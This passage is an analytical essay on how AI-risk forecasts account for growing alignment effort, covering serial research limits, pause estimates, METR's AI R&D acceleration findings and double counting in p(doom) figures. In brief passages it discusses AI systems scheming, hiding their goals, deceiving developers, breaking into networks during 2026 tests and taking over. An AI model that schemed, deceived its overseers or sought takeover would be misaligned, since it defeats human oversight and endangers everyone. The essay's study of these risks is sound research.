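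AI could also remove some of the institutional barriers, for example by helping DeepMind test each safety change to Gemini. Chen and colleagues' evaluator already does this kind of testing on a small scale when it rejects methods that damage a model's other abilities. Checking a hundred requirements in Gemini is far harder than checking three abilities in a small model, but a company has commercial reasons to automate it.

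The decisions that people make about AI would be harder to speed up. Shah is much less confident that governance will keep up, since it requires different skills, which AI systems that are excellent at machine learning research may lack. Even if they are good at governance, he doubts that people who work on it will be as eager to use them as capability researchers are. A company could have a thousand AI systems doing research and producing sound warnings about its next model, while its board and the government still take months to decide how to respond. Shah thinks this problem is neglected enough that working on it is one of the top two things he would do if he had to change careers.

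## Whether effort that arrives late can still work

If AI systems supply most of the labour, most alignment research will happen shortly before dangerous systems exist, or while companies are building them. A forecast that adds up researcher-years gives this late work the same weight as earlier work, which is right only if a thousand people can do as much in one year as one person could do in a thousand years.

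### Work that extra people can't speed up

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, invented an example in which extra researchers can't make up for a late start. Suppose that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. The work within each of these pieces is *serial*, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so adding a second researcher doesn't make it go faster.

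Suppose four researchers work on the serial pieces and everybody else does the parallel work:

| Researchers | Parallel pieces finished after | Serial pieces finished after | Whole problem solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 94 | 10 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 184 | 5 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| 1,840 | 5 years | 25 years | 25 years |

Beyond the fortieth researcher, extra people finish the parallel work earlier but don't bring the solution any closer. If AGI is 26 years away, the researchers have one year to spare, so a project that brought AGI two years closer would be fatal even if it completed all 900 years of parallel work. Soares uses the example to argue against people who justify speeding up AI by pointing to the alignment research they produce along the way. Forecasters also have to consider when the effort starts. A surge of money in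 year 20 would not speed up the serial work, and if nobody has begun that work by the end of the first year, no later budget can make up for the delay.

Soares calls this a toy model, but he thinks serial time is the scarce resource in alignment. His rule of thumb is that many people can observe the behaviour of current models in parallel, while a theory of how minds and optimisation work has to develop step by step. He thinks something like general relativity would be hard to reach without a researcher who spends years rebuilding the basic concepts. Some fields also had to wait for a new generation of researchers who knew the old concepts well enough to see what was wrong with them and were young enough to try something else. If alignment has to wait for a new generation three times, five years will hardly be enough, however many people join.

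The example fits alignment only if developers need such a theory before they build a dangerous system. Shah and Leike both expect to make AI safe largely by finding and fixing faults in one model after another, which can be done in short pieces of work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, who finds alignment easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". Garriga-Alonso thinks these failures are survivable because new models require too much capital for any one of them to bring a decisive advantage. That may stop being true in a takeoff. Ajeya Cotra, who used to run Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants, pointed out in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that small leads can widen once AI speeds up its own development.

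How much extra researchers can speed up a serial piece also depends on why it takes so long. Cotra expects deep theoretical problems to need several leaps, each hard to think of until somebody has made the one before. A hundred AI systems can all look for the next leap, but they still have to make three or four of them in order. If finding a leap depends on luck and would take one researcher ten years on average, a hundred researchers searching independently would need about five weeks. If it requires ten years of study first, a hundred researchers would need ten years too. Soares's historical cases sound more like the ones that require long study, and even when a leap depends on luck, a hundred copies of one model don't search independently.

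### What late researchers would have

Researchers who start late would know much better what they are working on. Early work can miss its target. Opinion has changed, for example, on putting alignment research into a model's training text. Late starters who have caught a real model scheming can test a method on it instead of guessing from weaker models. They would also have better tools, and a visible danger should attract talented people who now work on other things. Soares accepts for the sake of argument that many researcher-years could remain at that point, but replies that they would do little for the work that must be done in sequence.

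Researchers who start late might have little time to study the dangerous system. Aschenbrenner's growth model runs for centuries, but he considers a much faster change in *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He hopes that millions of automated researchers can finish the work of alignment. But he warns that developers could go in less than a year from systems on which improved versions of today's techniques mostly work to vastly superhuman systems that pose a new kind of problem. The systems most worth studying would exist only at the end of that year.

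AIs that do research could also do the serial work faster, which is the best answer to Soares. His 25 years assume people working at human speed, and a model that does everything ten times as fast would need two and a half. The wait for a new generation of researchers might also shrink, since a company can train a new model on the latest ideas within months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. Faster AI would not shorten steps that depend on a long experiment or a human decision.

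### How much research fits into a pause

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much alignment research a cautious group of developers could do with a small lead. In his scenario, the group keeps pace with its competitors until its next advance would bring a serious risk of AI takeover. It then stops all capability research and puts its AI systems on alignment until the others catch up. He assumed that:

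- The group trained its model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023, and uses the same chips to run it. Together, the copies produce about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second.
- A hundred tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's time.
- Each copy produces 50 tokens a second, and ten copies share the work of one researcher. Such a team works five times as fast as a person.
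- The teams work 24 hours a day instead of eight, which raises the factor from five to 15.

On these assumptions, each month of lead equals the work of 15,000 human researchers over 15 months. (His inputs give more than 40,000 researchers, because he includes the longer working day in the speed but leaves it out of the total.) A model trained in four months with 1,000 times as much computing power would supply a hundred times as many, or 1.5 million.

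If Finnveden's published figure is applied to Soares's example, a six-month lead would yield more than 110,000 person-years of research, over a hundred times what the problem requires, but only seven and a half years of serial research. The group would finish the parallel pieces in four months but run out of time on the serial ones, which would require a 20-month lead. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

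Finnveden more or less made up the figure of a hundred tokens. If the true number is a thousand, the group gets a tenth of the research. Human supervisors could slow everything down, because they are few and can't think 15 times as fast. If somebody steals the model, the whole lead disappears, and the group will mainly have helped less careful developers. The group may also need to sell access to the model to pay for it, which would probably give away some of its methods.

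He also warned that how much work the group can safely hand over depends on how good its alignment methods are when it pauses, and on how confident it can be in them. So anyone who wants this plan to work should do a lot of alignment research in advance. The group also needs to decide beforehand that it is willing to pause, because pausing at that moment would be an enormous commitment.

### The 6-to-12-month window

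*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the forecast that most alignment work will fall within a critical 6 to 12 months. The forecast is plausible if it refers only to the quantity of work. One month of Finnveden's pause would yield nearly 19,000 person-years of work, which would take the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's 2025 count three decades.

People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion that most current safety work is marginal, a view that *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports with some suspicion. Whether that is true depends on how early and late work combine. Suppose people produce 10 units of knowledge before the window and AI systems produce 1,000 during it. If the two amounts are just added together, doubling the early work raises the total by only about 1 percent. But early work also supplies the tests that the AI systems work towards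 and the methods that make it safe to rely on those systems. If the late output is proportional to the early work, doubling the early work roughly doubles the total.

Chen and colleagues' agents did worse in the one trial without a survey of human research, which is a little evidence that a foundation of human research matters. Finnveden's warning also supports this, as does Gan's result that safety spending should come early.

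Cotra thinks the plan of using early AI systems to make later ones safe is basically sound, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on some version of it. For it to work, AI must become very useful for safety research before it becomes uncontrollable, and people must notice this with at least several months to spare. The plan could also fail if an AI system were very good at making its successors learn more efficiently but poor at everything else, because that time would then pass without any useful help. Cotra is fairly hopeful that this won't happen, because much safety research resembles ordinary machine learning and the safety researchers she knows already get large speedups from AI.

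She worries most that companies won't switch enough of their AI labour to safety. She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able human researchers that assigns only 100 of them to safety. That is 0.1 percent, far below the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic devotes to it, so her guess may be too pessimistic for at least one company. She also expects large companies to be bad at sudden changes, and would like them to steadily raise safety's share of AI labour as their models improve.

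Even so, Cotra does not think 12 months is enough by default. If there were clear signs that AI was about to go from automating its own research to vastly superhuman ability within a year, she would want society to stretch the transition to 10 or 20 years. People who cite the short window as a reason to expect low risk are therefore more optimistic than Cotra, who is one of the plan's best-known defenders.

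### When progress doubles

The most detailed evidence on how quickly the window could pass is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

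The actual pace could be slower than the estimate. The main measurement, an index of benchmark scores, grew 1.9 times as fast as before, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety, which would have been the most useful part for assessing safety effort.

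Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour the doubling implies. Capability depends on both better methods and more computing power for training, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Improving methods takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the chips for experiments don't grow faster, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present increase at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times.

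She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people could have given Anthropic the same speedup. If she is right, AI is already reducing the serial time that research takes. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, had made a more cautious estimate based on the amount of code Anthropic was producing. He estimated that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed with the analysis.

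Faster progress therefore leaves less time for safety work but adds labour to do it. Suppose that AI would have taken 24 months at the old pace to go from useful to uncontrollable, and now takes 12. Safety work that AI speeds up tenfold gains, because as much of it can now be done in 12 months as in 120 months before. Work that AI speeds up twofold breaks even, while work that still proceeds at human speed, such as negotiating an agreement between companies, loses half its time. On Cotra's figures, safety research that needs experiments as much as capability research does would speed up two to three times, so it would break even or gain a little.

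Safety effort that grows at a fixed yearly rate falls behind when AI progress speeds up. If the number of safety researchers rises 30 percent a year, it grows 69 percent over two years. At the doubled pace, AI makes two years of progress in one, and the number of researchers grows only 30 percent in that time. Progress may also accelerate further. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

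People may also notice the window late. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If a forecaster who follows the subject this closely can underestimate the speedup by so much, donors and governments may well fail to react in time.

### What the lags leave over

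Even if people react immediately, turning money into safer models takes time. Hiring takes months and training people takes longer, so someone who joins the field at the start of a 12-month window would still be a beginner at the end.

AI labour avoids most of this delay for companies that own the models, but outside groups have to buy it. Cotra expects the best models to be on sale at the start of the window, because the companies are competing closely. However, a company that pulls ahead might keep its best model to itself, or charge more than a charity can pay. She suggests that funders hold chips or AI-related shares as insurance, since these should rise in value with the price of AI labour. For the same reason, the donors' dependence on AI share prices has an advantage, though it is otherwise a weakness.

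Verification is slow too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research may produce safety assessments that are convincing but wrong, so developers can't safely skip such checks. Adoption then takes more time. Shah's team can make only a few safety changes to Gemini at a time, and a method that one company adopts doesn't protect against a dangerous model at another.

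These delays hurt most when the window is short, because they don't automatically shrink with it. Suppose a company needs METR's 16 weeks to confirm that the window has opened, four weeks to move its AI systems to alignment, and 12 weeks to test the results and build them into its models. All the numbers in this example except METR's are invented. The delays total 32 weeks, so a 52-week window leaves 20 weeks for research, which is nearly four years of serial work at ten times human speed. If progress doubles in speed and the window shrinks to 26 weeks, the delays outlast the window and the company finishes nothing in time.

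The company could save some of those weeks by running the stages at the same time, letting AI do part of the checking, or moving systems to alignment before it has confirmed anything. It could also lengthen the window. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after each new model would add 18 weeks. That would leave 12 weeks for research, enough for more than two years of serial work at the same tenfold speed.

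## Whether the assumption is disguised optimism

Late safety work may achieve little, so a forecaster who lowers a risk estimate because of it needs a reason for the size of the reduction. Critics charge that forecasters usually have no such reason, and that their low estimates depend on an expected response that nobody has measured.

Yudkowsky made this charge in the comments on *The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Some optimists expect developers to search hard for faults while AI is still weak, and to go no further until they have tested solutions. Yudkowsky replied that this could happen only in "an impossible pollyanna society", which is plainly not ours. One of the essay's editors similarly complained that people who count on a few years of human-level AI add up many long shots, such as a breakthrough in interpretability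 or a pause just before superintelligence, that would probably all fail together. With five long shots that each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 41 percent if they are independent, but 10 percent if they all succeed or fail together.

The charge of disguised optimism is most serious when the expected response has no limit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, from June 2025, Google's chief executive argues that if p(doom) is high, all of humanity will at some point unite to prevent doom, so the risk has a "self-modulating aspect". In the invented five-year example, danger doubles every year, and effort that also doubles keeps the total risk at 5 percent. If new evidence showed danger tripling every year, the five-year risk with fixed effort would rise from 28 to 88 percent. But a forecaster who reasons like Pichai can answer that effort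 will triple too, keeping the estimate at 5 percent, and can give the same answer to any later evidence about AI that would otherwise raise it.

The defence is that a best guess has to include what people are likely to do. Leaving the response out amounts to predicting that there won't be one, which is already wrong, since researchers, papers and donations have all increased. A forecast that includes a response can still be high. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thinks developers could get a lot of safety work out of human-level AI systems, but he still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent. The defence is right in principle, though it doesn't show that any particular forecaster has guessed the response well.

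### The opposite charge

MIRI writes in its essay that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. It adds that its research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90 percent without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Unlike the first forecast, which holds technical knowledge fixed, the second rules out only a change in policy, so alignment researchers could still learn a great deal before superintelligence arrives. Anybody who gives a similar answer to both must think that researchers won't learn enough to make extinction much less likely. Readers can therefore miss that the second forecast may include a pessimistic guess about safety effort.

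Shlegeris objected that the essay leaves out the years in which AI systems may be roughly as able as humans. During those years, AI's importance would be much more obvious, and developers could study how misalignment arises and use AI systems for alignment work. He thinks three such years would make a takeover about a third as likely. Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, also doubted that doom is clearly the default. He gave about a 60 percent chance that AI systems would not scheme until somewhat after they outclass top human experts at nearly everything, and about a 35 percent chance that this would happen and that people would also have enough time to hand alignment work over to such systems successfully. Allowing for other ways to succeed, he thought the odds were closer to even.

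The editor answered that it wasn't clear the gradual case would be better, and that a short introduction for the public can't cover every variation. Shlegeris replied, by analogy, that someone who fears an invasion of the United States but doesn't know on which coast shouldn't describe it as an invasion of the east coast.

Shlegeris's point about forecasting is right. Suppose the risk of takeover is 90 percent without a three-year period of human-level AI and 30 percent with one. If there is a 50 percent chance of getting such a period, the overall risk is 60 percent. To stay above 90 percent, a forecaster must be nearly certain that the period won't come or that it won't help. MIRI's staff mostly argue that it won't help. That position is coherent, but it is a claim about how well safety effort works and needs its own evidence.

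There is also some reason to doubt that the period will come in a useful form. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that there will be no clear gap between AI that can do expert-level research by itself and the wide deployment of powerful AI agents, so we shouldn't expect an AI scientist to arrive first and solve safety like a "deus ex machina". But the essay also predicts that AI will do an ever-growing share of safety research, so it doesn't support forecasts that assume fixed effort either.

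A forecast can hold alignment effort fixed and still be hopeful. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky finds some hope while using a method he calls *nearcasting*. He imagines powerful AI arriving in a world much like today's, so he doesn't have to guess how much the safety field will have grown.

### Effort of unstated size

A forecast that assumes alignment effort will grow with the danger can have five faults, any of which can occur alone. The forecaster may not say how much the effort will grow, may assume more growth than anyone has measured, or may count the same research twice. The forecaster may also take for granted that people will see the danger. Finally, someone may use the forecast to argue against the effort it relies on.

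Ord is fairly open about how much the response reduces risk, since his revolver image implies that it halves the total. But he gives no separate figure for AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes his warning that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, a margin larger than the twofold effect of the response.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, an essay from 2026, makes part of its assumption easier to see. The author combines the probabilities of a series of claims about AI and gets a 42.22 percent chance of doom. The author then gives 60 percent of the weight to superforecasters, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 percent:

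0.88 + 0.4 × (42.22 − 0.88) = 17.42.

Before this averaging, the author also gives a 14.58 percent probability to futures in which humanity comes close to doom but pulls back in time. If nobody pulled back in those futures, the 42 percent would become about 57 percent, so late rescue removes about a quarter of the risk in this part of the forecast. The superforecasters' figure includes whatever response they expected, but they did not have to say what that was. The final forecast is given to two decimal places, but most of its weight goes to the superforecasters' figure, whose assumption about safety effort is unknown.

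### More growth than anybody has measured

None of the forecasters gives a growth rate for safety effort, but we can calculate the rate that would produce the effect they expect. In the five-year example, effort has to grow 28 percent a year to halve the risk from 28 to 14 percent. That matches one of McAleese's estimates of growth in the number of technical safety researchers, so Ord's factor of two isn't extravagant if doubling the effort halves the hazard. If the hazard falls only with the square root of effort, effort must grow 64 percent a year, because 1.28² is about 1.64. The number of researchers has not grown nearly that fast, although donations recently have.

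Shah expects more, since his estimates for gradual and sudden takeoffs differ by a factor of seven. To reduce the risk that much in the example, from 28 to 4 percent, people would have to more than double their effort every year. Only the donations have grown that fast, and only for two years. The comparison is a little unfair to Shah, because a gradual takeoff also gives people more time, and because he relies on ordinary AI researchers, whom the headcounts mostly miss. But a better measurement of their work matters more for his forecast than for any other.

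Even an accurate forecast may have been wrong about effort. Transformer reports that Greenblatt thinks basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, while people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. A forecaster who expected a harder problem and a larger response could have been wrong about both and still given a sensible estimate of the risk. If that estimate was low, the risk would be low because the problem was easier than expected, not because of the response the forecaster had counted on.

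### The same research counted twice

Safety research can lower risk by making aligned systems easier to build and by helping people regain control after a misaligned system has done damage. A forecast can legitimately include both effects, but it is a mistake to estimate the second without considering whether the first succeeded, because that is evidence of how well the research went.

An invented case shows the problem. Suppose there are even odds that safety effort surges or stagnates:

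| | Chance of a misaligned system doing great damage | Chance that nobody then corrects it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort surges | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Effort stagnates | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | **20%** |

A forecaster who multiplies the two averages gets 40 percent of 40 percent, or 16 percent. The true risk is the average of 4 and 36 percent, which is 20 percent. The 16 percent is too low because the damage is evidence about effort. Effort stagnated in three-quarters of the worlds where the damage happens, so the chance that nobody corrects it is 50 percent, not 40. The forecaster counts the surge in effort once for preventing damage, then gives it the same weight in correcting damage, although the surge occurred in only a quarter of the worlds where there is damage to correct.

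Carlsmith's conditional probabilities guard against this mistake. But future research affects several of them, so readers can't tell how much lower the chance of failed correction would be without the condition.

The first version of *My P(doom)*, published in 2025, made the mistake more clearly. It allowed for AI companies stopping a misaligned system, because the people running them do not want to die. It then lowered the result again because company leaders and officials, who do not want to die either, had not halted AI development. Both steps rely on the same trust in the same people. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* calls the second step politically naive, since insiders may miss a risk in front of them, or see it and decide to go ahead. That step, together with discounts for superforecasters and for the failure of past doomsday predictions, had reduced the original estimate from 37.5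 to 3.38 percent.

Vague words can cause double counting too. *Different senses of alignment by default* uses "tractable alignment" for the view that alignment doesn't happen by default but is achievable with targeted research, feasible new policies and more concern among company employees. Someone might hear "alignment is tractable", enter a low difficulty, and then lower the risk estimate again for the research, policies and concern that made it tractable.

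### Danger that people can see

People respond to danger only after they notice it. Suppose that in the five-year example nobody is alarmed during the first three years, and effort begins to double only in the fourth. The yearly hazards are then 1, 2, 4, 4 and 4 percent, and the total risk is about 14 percent. Even unlimited effort from the fourth year on couldn't bring the total back to 5 percent, because the first three years alone carry a risk of about 7 percent.

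Diminishing returns raise the risk by a comparable amount. If effort doubles every year from the start but its effect grows only with its square root, the hazard still rises by about 41 percent a year and reaches 4 percent in the fifth year. The total risk is about 11 percent. To hold the hazard at 1 percent, effort would have to quadruple every year, reaching 256 times its original level by the fifth year.

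| Safety effort | Effort in year five | How effort counts | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | In full | 28% |
| Doubles yearly | 16 | In full | 5% |
| Doubles yearly | 16 | Square root | 11% |
| Starts doubling in year four | 4 | In full | 14% |
| Starts doubling in year four | 4 | Square root | 19% |
| Grows 21% a year | 2.1 | In full | 16% |

Two forecasters can therefore agree that effort will double every year and still publish risk estimates of 5 and 11 percent. Doubling that starts late and has diminishing returns leaves more risk than steady growth of 21 percent without diminishing returns, even though effort ends up nearly twice as high. The forecast depends on when the growth starts and how much the added effort helps, as well as on the growth rate.

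MIRI gives two reasons to expect a late start besides the possibility that training teaches models to hide their faults. The first AI systems to try deception are bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude that deception is no threat. By the time the evidence is clear, the economy may depend so heavily on AI that governments find it too expensive to stop.

Yudkowsky adds that developers can safely learn from their mistakes only while AI is too weak to take over, and then have to hope that the lessons still apply once it can. He imagines that 24 things change between those two stages. Developers notice early signs of 12 changes, anticipate and test for another six, and miss the last six. He says everyone dies if those six defeat a third of the developers' solutions.

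A commenter questioned that last step. If any one of the solutions is enough, losing a third of them needn't be fatal. If three independent safeguards each have a two-thirds chance of still working, the chance that all three work is 30 percent, while the chance that at least one works is 96 percent. Real safeguards will not be fully independent, so the actual chance of success lies somewhere between those figures, but Yudkowsky's fractions alone don't show that failure is likely.

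Shlegeris replied instead that the result depends on whether AI systems start to want a takeover at about the same time as they become able to carry one out. If they want it much earlier, developers can catch weak systems plotting and test ways to prevent it. If they want it much later, developers will have very capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that both happen close together, which becomes more likely as progress speeds up. This argument is stronger than a general faith in warnings because it doesn't depend on the danger being visible in every case.

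Some warnings did come in 2026, when AI systems broke into real computer networks during tests. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites a "flurry of interest" from companies and officials afterwards. Its author became more hopeful that people will identify a misaligned AI and stop it in time, but still puts the chance at only 30 percent. The incidents are good evidence that people react to misbehaviour they can see, but much weaker evidence about how they would handle an AI system that hides its goals, because people learn only about the cases somebody catches.

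### When the forecast undermines the effort

A forecast that relies on future effort can discourage that effort. Suppose forecasters expect effort to double every year and publish a risk of 5 percent. Because the forecast reassures them, donors and governments let effort grow by only 21 percent, and the risk rises to 16 percent.

This could happen to Shah's original forecast. He expected longtermists to lower the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. If longtermists took the 1 in 20 as a reason to work on something else, the risk would go back to 1 in 10.

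A donor can make a more careful argument, that so many others will work on the problem that one more contribution hardly matters. Shah did think that a surprisingly large effort would lower the risk only from 1 in 20 to 1 in 25 or 1 in 30. But that would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by 1 to 1.7 percentage points, which is worth a great deal of money to anyone who takes the forecast seriously.

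None of the forecasters here uses a low risk estimate to argue for less alignment work. Ord and Karnofsky argue for more, and Shah does this work professionally. Their readers might argue for less, though, especially those who expect AI systems to do nearly all the alignment research later and conclude that today's work matters little.

Publishing only alarming figures carries the opposite danger. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* shared Nielsen's complaint that probabilities of doom quoted without their conditions create "a sense of fatalistic futility". Another pointed out that people who warn of a high risk are often asking for money to reduce it and don't expect to be alive if they are right. They therefore have little incentive to be accurate, which is a reason to check a high figure that assumes fixed effort as carefully as a low figure that assumes effort will respond to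 the danger.

### How the forecasts fare

| Forecast | Is the size of the response stated? | Does it need more growth than measured? | Is research counted twice? | Must people see the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | For total risk only | Not if returns are proportional | No sign of it | Yes |
| Shah | For longtermists only | Possibly | No sign of it | Yes |
| Carlsmith | No | Unknown | Guarded against | Partly; he expects some warnings to fade |
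| Greenblatt's company spending 5% | Yes | No; the share is constant | No sign of it | No |
| Pichai | No | Unknown | Too vague to tell | Yes |
| *My P(doom)*, 2025 version | No | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* | Partly | Unknown | No sign of it | Partly |

Disguised optimism is a fair description of Pichai's argument and of the 2025 version of *My P(doom)*, which its author has since corrected. It is too harsh for Ord and Shah, who say they expect a response, and the effects they quantify are modest. Their main weakness is that they rely on people seeing the danger early enough, without saying how much higher the risk would be otherwise. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but gives readers no way to change his assumption. Greenblatt's quick guess in a comment thread is the best of these, mainly because he specified the effort before estimating the risk.

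### Reporting risk by level of response

A reader who discussed Ord's figures online suggested that forecasters estimate the risk under several possible responses to the danger, such as the one they expect, a wiser one and a worse one, and give the probability of each response. Readers who disagree with those probabilities could then substitute their own and keep the rest of the forecast.

Greenblatt has come closest to doing this for AI. He describes five plans, A to E, in order of falling political will, and the risk rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on reducing the risk. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. Because each plan has its own risk estimate, readers can tell that the worst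 case is not a prediction.

Ord prefers unconditional estimates because it is often unclear what a conditional estimate assumes, and that problem arises here. "A strong response" could mean more money, more time, better managers or all of these, and Greenblatt's plans change several at once. Writing the assumptions down helps, because readers can then at least judge how likely they are. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* specifies for its version of Plan C that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

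A subtler problem remains even when everyone agrees on the description. People make a large effort partly *because* the danger looks serious, so learning that they made one is bad news about the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a surge in effort halves the risk either way:

| | Chance of a surge | Risk with a surge | Risk without one |
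|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Alignment is hard | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Both together | 30% | **17%** | **16%** |

Overall, catastrophe is slightly more likely in the worlds with a surge, because most surges happen where alignment is hard. A forecaster who reported these two totals would make safety effort look useless, even though it halves the risk in every world.

The forecaster should instead ask what would happen if people made the larger effort in all of these worlds, whatever the difficulty. The risk would then be 10.5 percent with a surge and 21 percent without one. Somebody deciding whether to fund safety work needs these two figures, while the 17 percent is for somebody who has heard that a surge has taken place and wants to know how worried to be. Forecasters who give risk by level of response should state which of these purposes their figures serve.
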